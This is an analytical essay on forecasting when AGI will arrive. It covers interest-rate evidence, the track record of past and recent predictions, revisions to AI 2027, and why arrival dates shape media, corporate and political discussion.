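Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and any yearly risk of catastrophe adds to it. If impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and the aversion is 1, the real rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% instead, the real rate would be 31%. A more elaborate model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives a similar rate, about 35%, once AI has raised growth to 30% a year.

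Actual rates have been far below that. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reported that on 10 May 2023 the real interest rate was 1.2% for one year and 1.6% for thirty years. It called the one-year rate "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. That claim is too strong, because in the simple theory a one-year rate depends on what people expect over the next year, so a boom in 2040 should hardly affect it.

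The thirty-year rate is more relevant, but it is still a weaker test than it looks. A bond that pays one dollar in thirty years is valuable mainly if life goes on as usual. If AI has made everyone enormously rich by then, an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to its owner, and if AI has killed everyone, it is worth nothing. If investors thought there was a 50% chance that life would go on as usual, they would pay about half the normal price for the bond. That would raise the return by only 2.3 percentage points a year, because the gain is spread over thirty years. A 20% chance of one of the extreme outcomes would add about 0.7 points, and a 90% chance would add about 8.

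Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group did not think a transformation within a couple of decades was nearly certain, but much weaker evidence that they gave it less than a one in five chance. Government borrowing, ageing populations or central-bank policy could easily hide a 0.7-point change in rates.

Later researchers looked at how bond prices move when companies release new models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes the first such test, in which Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell around major releases in 2023 and 2024. Together, these movements left yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, compared with an average of about 4.25%. If each release had convinced investors that a boom or a catastrophe was closer, yields should have risen. Within the theory, the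 fall would mean that investors had lowered their expectations of growth or come to think the extreme outcomes less likely, which can happen when a release is less impressive than they had feared or hoped.

The result depends heavily on which releases are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reproduced the fall, but found that yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With both kinds of release included, the total effect was much smaller and hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may see the two kinds of model differently, or the original pattern may have been partly chance. There were few major releases in those two years, and bond yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI.

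The theory also leaves out a reason to save more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* models an economy in which the amount of AI labour people control depends on how wealthy they are when it arrives. Anyone who expects that has a reason to build up wealth beforehand, even if they also expect the economy to boom.

Investors could also simply be wrong. Normally, people who know better can correct a mistaken price by betting against it. For example, someone who expects interest rates to rise can profit by selling long-term bonds. But betting on AGI this way is unusually unattractive, because the winner may not survive to collect if AI causes a catastrophe, and will have less need for the money if AI makes everyone rich. Even investors who expect AGI soon may therefore not make the bet, leaving the price uncorrected.

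Interest rates reflect investors' expectations about the economy rather than the technology. An investor who expected AGI in 2028 but thought firms would take twenty years to adopt it would have little reason to demand a higher rate on a ten-year bond.

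## How well have past forecasts held up?

Track records might help in choosing between people who expect AGI in 2027 and people who expect it in the 2040s. Forecasts go back to the 1950s and have erred in both directions. The early dates that researchers set for human-level AI passed without it. In recent years, forecasts of AI test scores and revenue made a year or more ahead have mostly been too low.

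### Simon, Good and Minsky

The prediction critics quote most often is by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the line to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016) traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980.

Muehlhauser thinks the line is milder in context, because Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. That context softens his forecast about employment more than his forecast about machines. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at nursing, it can make sense to leave the nursing to people, even though the machine could do both. Simon's technical claim was still badly wrong. In 1957 he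 had also said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997.

I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, kept changing his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date of the explosion itself. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved sixteen years later between 1962 and 1970, and the end of his last range passed in 2004.

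The most extreme early forecast may be an invention. In Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for Life magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and told an interviewer in the 1990s that Darrach had made it up. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to doubt Darrach:

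- Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.
- Raphael also said that the team never demonstrated the robot for Darrach, who described following it down a corridor.
- Darrach misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed. He later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977. But Minsky did publish an optimistic forecast in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

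Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% in more than fifty. The most common answer was right, since no such machine existed by 2022, but nearly three in five respondents had expected one by then. People who cite Simon to show that AI researchers always promise too much are relying on a few prominent optimists.

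### Is AGI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, which they called weak evidence for the joke. Of the 33 non-expert predictions, 13 (39%) fell in the same range. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from anyone else's.

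That conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published data had no column for experts. They had apparently used a column recording whether a forecast *relied on expert authority*, which often meant an expert's unexplained hunch. Kurzweil and Good therefore each appeared once among the experts and once among the non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had shared their data.

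Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field.

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Researchers working on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose the 10–25 year range, though the groups are small. Müller and Bostrom later found a similar pattern, with people at AGI conferences giving the earliest dates.

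AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and survey summaries from the same collection, leaving 65 predictions. Forecasters before and after 2000 tended to place AI about equally far in the future. That is what one would expect if AI always seemed twenty years away, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, so the typical wait had little time to change. The six predictions from before 1980 were clearly more optimistic than the rest. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a date in public gave roughly a decade less time than similar people in surveys, probably because people with exciting predictions are more likely to share them.

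The collection is a poor sample of what researchers believed. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the 65 predictions come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one man's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

#### Do forecasters expect AGI just in time to save them?

Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes–Garreau law, the common suspicion that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They compared the dates in 55 predictions with the year each forecaster could expect to die. Only 12 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

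In a different test, AI Impacts checked whether older forecasters predicted much shorter waits for AI, as the Maes-Garreau law implies, and found almost no correlation between age and wait (−0.017). AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law may still apply to technologies that would save people more directly, such as copying a mind into a computer. Pattie Maes of MIT reported seeing the pattern in predictions of that kind, but nobody kept her data.

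#### Dates that are still open

The median date in Armstrong and Sotala's collection is 2030, so roughly half of the predicted dates are still in the future. Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence also ends in 2030, and Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions and has AI models check its verdicts, lists a Turing test pass by 2029 as on track. Whether Kurzweil is right may depend on the judges, since fooling someone for five minutes is much easier than fooling an expert who asks questions for hours. His Singularity prediction can't be scored until 2045, and perhaps not even then, because he has changed his definition of the term.

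### Recent forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate overall.

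Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. AI systems did much better than expected on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky also won a bet with Paul Christiano as a result.

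One surprise of this size proves little, because something with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. The forecasters also erred in the same direction on the other AI tests, which is more telling.

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel, with what happened. The table shows some of his comparisons and one on programming from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

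| What they forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Median LEAP expert | 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
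| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, December 2024 | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026 |

Some of these misses are less certain than they look. The programming result was five problems solved out of fifteen. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the best earlier models had each solved one problem but together had solved three, so the field as a whole advanced from three to five. The test's problems also change over time, which may be why Todd gives a much higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025. The mathematics result is OpenAI's claim to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which could take years to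 validate fully. If the solution holds, the typical researcher's forecast, made less than two years earlier, was off by 28 years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd blames his early misses mainly on two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or slow down again, so he often forecast something halfway between. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a score rise by two points and expects two more will soon make forecasts that are far too low.

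Todd writes that superforecasters and the public did worst, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. Three of Todd's own five formal forecasts were within his stated range, and two were much too slow. He isn't a neutral judge, since he published a case for AGI by 2030 in March 2025, but he reports the results that count against him. For example, he expected the leading AI companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. He also says most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

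### Recent forecasts that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss and cites figures showing that the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, or 17.3%. This growth is stronger evidence against his advice, which would have contributed to a shortage if people had followed it, than against his forecast. Hospitals could have kept hiring radiologists for their other work even if a program read scans more accurately than a person.

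The same website marks three forecasts by company leaders as misses:

- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Including Hinton's, four of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026 were misses. The exception was Yudkowsky's olympiad bet. This record seems to contradict Todd's view that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, but Todd considers how late a forecast was, while the website collects the most prominent predictions and counts one that comes true six months late as a complete failure. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so Amodei may have been about a year early about his own company and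 was probably further off about others. Musk's date is harder to defend, because no commonly used test showed a machine smarter than every human by the end of 2025.

Even small errors in timing matter to people making plans. A business that hired no programmers in 2025 because of Amodei's forecast would have been in trouble even if the forecast was off by only a year.

### How the AI 2027 authors changed their dates

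*AI 2027* is the easiest recent forecast to grade because it describes events month by month. Observer (2026) reports that in February 2026 its authors judged progress to be running at about two-thirds of the pace in their story. By August they put it at 70–90%. Revenue grew well beyond the forecast. In the story, the leading company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. In November the authors reported that the real world was five months ahead of the story, but this covers only how much AI speeds up AI research, while the February and August estimates covered overall progress.

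The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026, though newspapers have made the first move look bigger than it was. The authors' mode, or single most likely year, was 2027, and their medians were later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project complains that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared that old mode with new medians. That comparison can make a forecast seem to have moved years later even when the forecaster hasn't changed her mind. The authors accept some of the blame because they hadn't reported their old medians prominently.

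The table compares only medians.

| Date of forecast | Automated coder | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027–2028 | – |
| December 2025 | Three to five years later than the old model | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | About the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | 2027 or earlier | 2027 |

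The first two rows come from models and the last two are personal forecasts, so the shift between December and August is only approximate. The April 2025 milestone was a "superhuman coder", which is similar but not identical to an automated coder. The last date for the automated coder is inferred from the date for the superhuman researcher. The automated coder comes first in the forecasters' model, so its median can't be later than the researcher's.

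#### Learning or overreaction?

Forecasters should change their forecasts in response to evidence, but there is a limit to how much a good forecaster should swing back and forth. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question can be measured by multiplying the probability of "yes" by the probability of "no", so a 50% forecast has an uncertainty of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a forecaster weighs evidence correctly, the squares of the changes in her probability should, on average, add up to the fall in her uncertainty.

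In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance, cuts this to 20%, and then raises it to 60%. The squares of the two changes are 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.25. But her uncertainty, p(1 − p), has fallen by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24, so she is barely more certain than when she started. This can happen once to a good forecaster who gets an unlucky run of evidence, but if it keeps happening, she is overreacting.

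Lifland and colleagues haven't published enough comparable probabilities for this test, so we can only examine why they changed their AI 2027 forecasts. They moved to later dates in December 2025 mostly because they corrected their own model. The correction shows a kind of learning, but it also means that the earlier dates had rested on a doubtful calculation. The August change was small, and they described their timelines as only "slightly shorter" than in the previous update.

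The November change was much bigger. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report on Anthropic as the largest single source of the change, and warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors. In August, Lifland gave only a 10% chance of even an automated coder by June 2027. Suppose this implied a 20% chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Raising 20% to 50% requires evidence that is four times as likely if that researcher arrives by then as if it doesn't. METR's report might be that strong if AI progress at Anthropic really has doubled. If the true figure is near 1.3, which METR also considered possible, the report is much weaker evidence. Lifland and colleagues were right to move their forecast earlier, but a change this large relies heavily on an estimate that METR itself hedged heavily.

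### Why success on benchmarks says little about dating AGI

Forecasters' recent accuracy on benchmarks is not enough reason to trust their AGI dates. To forecast a benchmark, they only have to estimate how fast a score will rise. To forecast AGI, they also have to decide which score would amount to AGI, and nobody knows that. Someone in 2025 could have predicted the exact FrontierMath score for September 2026, 94%, and still had no idea whether a system with that score could run an accounts department.

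Benchmark forecasters also have more chance to learn from their mistakes than AGI forecasters do. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Todd, for example, had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. No prediction of AGI's date has yet come true, so forecasters have had no chance to learn which methods work for predicting it.

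The recent misses also amount to fewer independent tests than they appear to. Mathematics scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue all rose quickly after 2024 for largely the same reasons, so a forecaster who expected this acceleration would have done well on all of them. Someone who always guesses high would have done well too. That habit would have put Simon near the top of Todd's rankings, even though his high guess in 1960 was badly wrong.

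Forecasts of AGI are also less stable than forecasts of test scores. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published the AGI answers from the 2022 tournament. About 30 superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or change the economy as much as that would. The chance was lower despite the twenty extra years, though the second definition was more demanding and the group was larger. The superforecasters' median date for a system with four specified abilities, including passing a two-hour Turing test, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The experts' olympiad forecast was more accurate, but that doesn't show that 2046 is the better date.

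Armstrong and Sotala offer one reason why a good record of predicting test scores might still matter. They distinguish progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress by insight, which depends on ideas nobody has had yet. People are fairly good at forecasting grind, so those who predicted test scores well should have some advantage in dating AGI if it needs only more of the work that has been raising those scores, but little or none if it needs a new insight. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. If the proof that Mowshowitz reported in 2026 stands, more of the same work on AI systems has produced at least one such insight, in a field where a computer can check the answer.

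## Why does the arrival date frame so much of the public discussion?

Nobody has a proven method for predicting when AGI will arrive, yet predicted dates keep turning up in surveys, bets, interviews and headlines. Journalists and politicians discuss the arrival date far less than things AI does now or may soon do, such as replacing workers, faking videos and leaking private data. The date dominates a smaller conversation among AI companies, safety researchers, forecasters and the people who interview them, and parts of that conversation reach the wider public.

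### How much of the discussion is about AGI?

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, notes that there is still little large-scale research on how people talk about it. The existing studies count themes or risks rather than arrival dates, so they measure interest in dates only indirectly.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), one of the widest studies of AI news coverage, covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o picked out the 16,312 articles that reported an actual or possible harm and sorted the harms into categories. One article could count in several rows of this table.

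| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including job losses | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Effects on the mind, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Loss of privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Abusive or dangerous content | 8.3% |
| Existential threats | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

Economic harm appeared three and a half times as often as existential threats, a category that includes extinction and loss of control over AI. Many of the articles on existential threats probably gave no date. On the other hand, an article that predicted AGI by 2030 but mentioned no harm would not be in the table. The figures are also rough. In a test sample, GPT-4o put 14.6% of the harms in a plainly wrong category, and errors at that rate could greatly change the count for a small category. Paywalls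 and dead links made about three-quarters of the selected articles unavailable to the researchers.

The same team's six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found that about a fifth of the American articles that reported harms mentioned the safety, failures or limitations of AI systems. Under that one label, left-wing outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets tended to write about machines that might wipe out humanity.

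Smaller studies mostly agree that AGI is a minority topic in news coverage. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, examined 208 articles from three leading American newspapers in the year to June 2022, before ChatGPT, and found more coverage of everyday uses and current effects than of speculative futures. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles using language associated with danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release, but this included danger of any kind. A Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), is a partial exception. Of its 74 articles, nine were mainly about risk, including one that called ChatGPT a small step from AGI, and only five were mainly about the labour market. The most common theme was ethics, with 16 articles.

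Politicians have talked about AI more each year, and increasingly in connection with work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the proportion of those speeches connected to work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches on AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2% to nearly 0.6%. The paper didn't count mentions of AGI, so the other two-thirds of AI speeches could be about anything from deepfakes to extinction.

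*What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post from January 2026, gives a direct but crude count of the members of the US Congress who take AGI seriously in public. One AI model looked up every member's public statements on AI, and another scored them. Roughly 20 members, about 4% of Congress, took AGI seriously, and 151 had said nothing substantial about AI. The post's author calls the scores noisy, and a commenter warned that what politicians say can differ from how they vote.

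Much of Congress's work on AI concerns harms that already exist. According to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*, the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, and committees in both chambers held hearings on chatbots that may harm children. An article on Representative Min's website reports that members' worries at a House roundtable in April 2026 ranged from federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data to "destruction".

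These counts have two large gaps. The news studies stop before *AI 2027* appeared, and none of the studies covers podcasts or social media. Several forecasts described earlier came from podcasts, including Huang's claim that AGI had arrived and those Karpathy and Christiano gave in interviews. Someone who follows those shows could reasonably think everyone is arguing about dates, while a newspaper reader or a member of parliament would rarely come across the argument.

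### A year makes a good headline

The date spreads beyond specialists partly because it needs little explanation. A reader can compare 2027 with 2050 without knowing what either forecaster means by AGI. Reporters also get a new story whenever someone revises a forecast. Concerns about slower changes, such as people losing the habit of thinking for themselves, give reporters no deadline to write about.

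*AI 2027* benefited from this more than any other recent forecast. It had a year in its title and told its story month by month. Vice President JD Vance seems to have read it. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "the paper" by an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo. Even its critics treated it as a story. Gary Marcus compared it to a Netflix thriller and called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent.

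The newspapers that compared the project's old mode with its new medians made a modest revision look like a long delay. The invented forecaster in the first section had a mode of 2030 and a median of 2036. A reporter who made the same comparison could announce a six-year delay even though the forecaster had changed nothing.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* compared 2027, "the most likely year" for AI to automate coding, with Kokotajlo's new estimate of "around 2030". But the article also quoted his own account, in which the change was small, since his group had expected a date later than 2027 from the start and its timelines were now "a bit longer still".

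The article's figures for superintelligence are also inconsistent. It put superintelligence in late 2027 in the original story and in 2034 in the new model, about seven years later, but described the delay as "about a three-year" one. Three years is roughly the gap between 2027 and Kokotajlo's personal estimate of 2030. The article had mixed dates from a fictional story, one man's forecast and a model's output.

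Its headline is an even clearer example of a date dominating a story, because it attached an expert's warning to a "doom timeline" that he had rejected. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, said AI could be the last technology humanity ever builds if nobody works out how to make it safe. He told the newspaper that he disagreed with the *AI 2027* timeline, that it was hard to put any date on AI's progress, and that his main worry was people's growing dependence on AI.

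*AI 2027* added to the focus on arrival dates because its title sounds like a prediction for 2027, whatever median dates the forecasters give.

### What AI companies gain from an early date

Reporters also hear about AGI from people who have reason to discuss it. In *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, the media-measurement firm Carma describes its analysis of 12,000 articles published in 2025. Among leaders in AI, Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage, Elon Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%. Altman and Musk, the two most covered, have both made well-known early forecasts. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools.

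Companies are well represented at legislative hearings too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry.

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If a company says it exists to build something, people will ask when the thing will be ready. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues that the arrival date is also central to how these companies raise money.

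The arrival date matters to investors because a later payout is worth less today. For an investor who wants a return of 25% a year for taking a large risk, a payout of $100 billion is worth about $51 billion today if it comes in three years, and about $1.2 billion if it comes in 20. She should therefore be willing to pay more than forty times as much for the same invention if she believes the earlier date.

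But investors will sometimes fund work on superintelligence without being given a date for its arrival. AI Now cites a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that put the value of Ilya Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence, at $30 billion less than a year after he left OpenAI. The company had no product on sale and no published deadline. Its investors presumably expected superintelligence soon enough to be worth the wait.

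An early date may help with recruitment in the same way. A young researcher who expects AGI in three years has a reason to join a leading company now instead of finishing a doctorate. This effect is plausible but hard to separate from the effect of the high salaries and computing power these companies also offer.

#### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

The arrival of AGI had legal consequences for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Microsoft had the right to use OpenAI's technology, except for AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. An early declaration could therefore have denied Microsoft access to the most valuable product of its investment.

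According to a December 2024 press report cited by the AI Now Institute, the two companies agreed to define AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. This financial test has little to do with intelligence. A mediocre chatbot would pass if it sold enough advertising, and an AI that could do every job in the world would fail if competition kept its price close to its running costs.

OpenAI and Microsoft revised the terms in October 2025 to require an independent panel of experts to confirm any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI. Much less now depended on the declaration, although OpenAI still had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived.

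The clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft complicates the claim that AI companies always gain from saying AGI is close. An early date was attractive when OpenAI was raising money. But the agreement used a financial definition of AGI, which OpenAI was far from meeting because it was losing money. Because the definitions differed, the company could truthfully tell an interviewer that AGI was a few years away while telling its lawyers that it wasn't in sight.

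### Why safety researchers want a date

People who work on the dangers of AI can use an expected arrival date to judge which projects would finish in time. A researcher in 2026 might share the median view of the safety summit's attendees, that there is an even chance of AGI by 2033. Suppose she is choosing between a modest safety technique that would take two years to develop and a much better one that would take ten. The better technique would be ready in 2036, when by her forecast AGI would probably already exist. If she expected AGI in 2060 instead, she should choose the ten-year project.

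A date also adds urgency, which helps people who are asking governments and donors to act. Kokotajlo and his colleagues could have published their reasoning without a story, but far fewer people would have read it. However, if the date passes without the predicted event, the next warning is easier to ignore, even if the forecaster gave that date only a one in four chance.

Some writers on AI risk reject this framing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal on AI and national security, finds "no clear finish line" for AGI, because an AI can be brilliant at some tasks and hopeless at others. It suggests watching three abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. An AI that could help design a virus would be dangerous even if it couldn't fold clothes. This approach avoids the argument over what counts as AGI, but people preparing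 for AI-designed viruses would still want a rough forecast of when AI could design them.

### Why governments talk about a race

Politicians who describe AI development as a race can treat the arrival of AGI as its finish line. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and told colleagues that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Dusty Johnson's guess that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, a danger that would remain even if the United States won the race.

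*What Washington Says About AGI* names 21 members of Congress who take AGI seriously. Its author describes seven of them, six Republicans and one Democrat, as concerned mainly or only with beating China. Others on the list, such as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, also worry about safety.

When people talk about a race to AGI, who gets there first matters more than the exact date. A general might not care whether AGI comes in 2029 or 2033, so long as her side gets it first. But the race seems urgent only if the date is fairly early, because a six-month lead today would hardly matter if everyone thought AGI was 40 years away. One Senate bill focuses on rivals' progress, and its summary on Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, gives no date for AGI. According to the summary, the bill would set up a Defense Department committee to assess how far rival countries have got towards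 AGI, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense would have to send its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027.

AGI makes the case for investing in AI more dramatic, but governments would probably want more AI even if nobody had heard of AGI. Chueri and Törnberg studied politicians' proposals for responding to AI's effects on work and found that 55.2% were to invest in AI or encourage its use, while 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it. Parties of the centre and right mostly favoured investment, often for familiar reasons such as productivity and competitiveness.

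### AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments"

The AI Now Institute objects less to any particular date than to what people use it to justify. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so large and so vague that it takes priority over every other concern. Its main example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on climate change. As AI Now presents it, his reasoning was roughly this:

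1. People are not organised well enough to solve climate change.
2. AGI has the best chance of solving it.
3. So companies should build more data centres, despite the emissions.

AI Now replies that the obstacle to solving climate change is a lack of political will, which a more intelligent machine might not supply. The argument that AGI will make up for data centres' emissions also depends on an unstated arrival date. If AGI came in 2029, the extra emissions might be small compared with the benefit, but if it came in 2070, data centres would have been adding to the problem for more than 40 years. Anyone who uses AGI to excuse present harm therefore needs an early date and should have to defend it.

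AI Now also cites a warning from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative to produce general advances in AI. Supporters promised new military powers and feared that Japan would get ahead. The programme failed even by its own standards. This history is a good reason to distrust talk of a race, but a weaker reason to distrust today's forecasts, because AI systems now do a great deal of paid work that the machines of the 1980s couldn't.

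#### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves tries to explain how a promise as large as AGI survives for so long. Ordinary hype about a technology rises quickly and often ends in disappointment. *Deep* hype is a promise to transform civilisation at some point in a vague future, so nobody can check it now, and attention and money keep coming. A company that promises a technology that could do anything can also change the product without giving up the promise, whereas one that promises a specific medicine has little left to sell if the medicine fails.

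According to the paper, it is uncertain what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will come and what it will be worth. Companies fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that people take seriously because they come from scientists and engineers. Venture capitalists then reward the boldest stories, since their business is to bet on things that don't exist yet. The paper argues that this makes private companies look like the natural guardians of humanity's future and makes democratic regulation look out of date.

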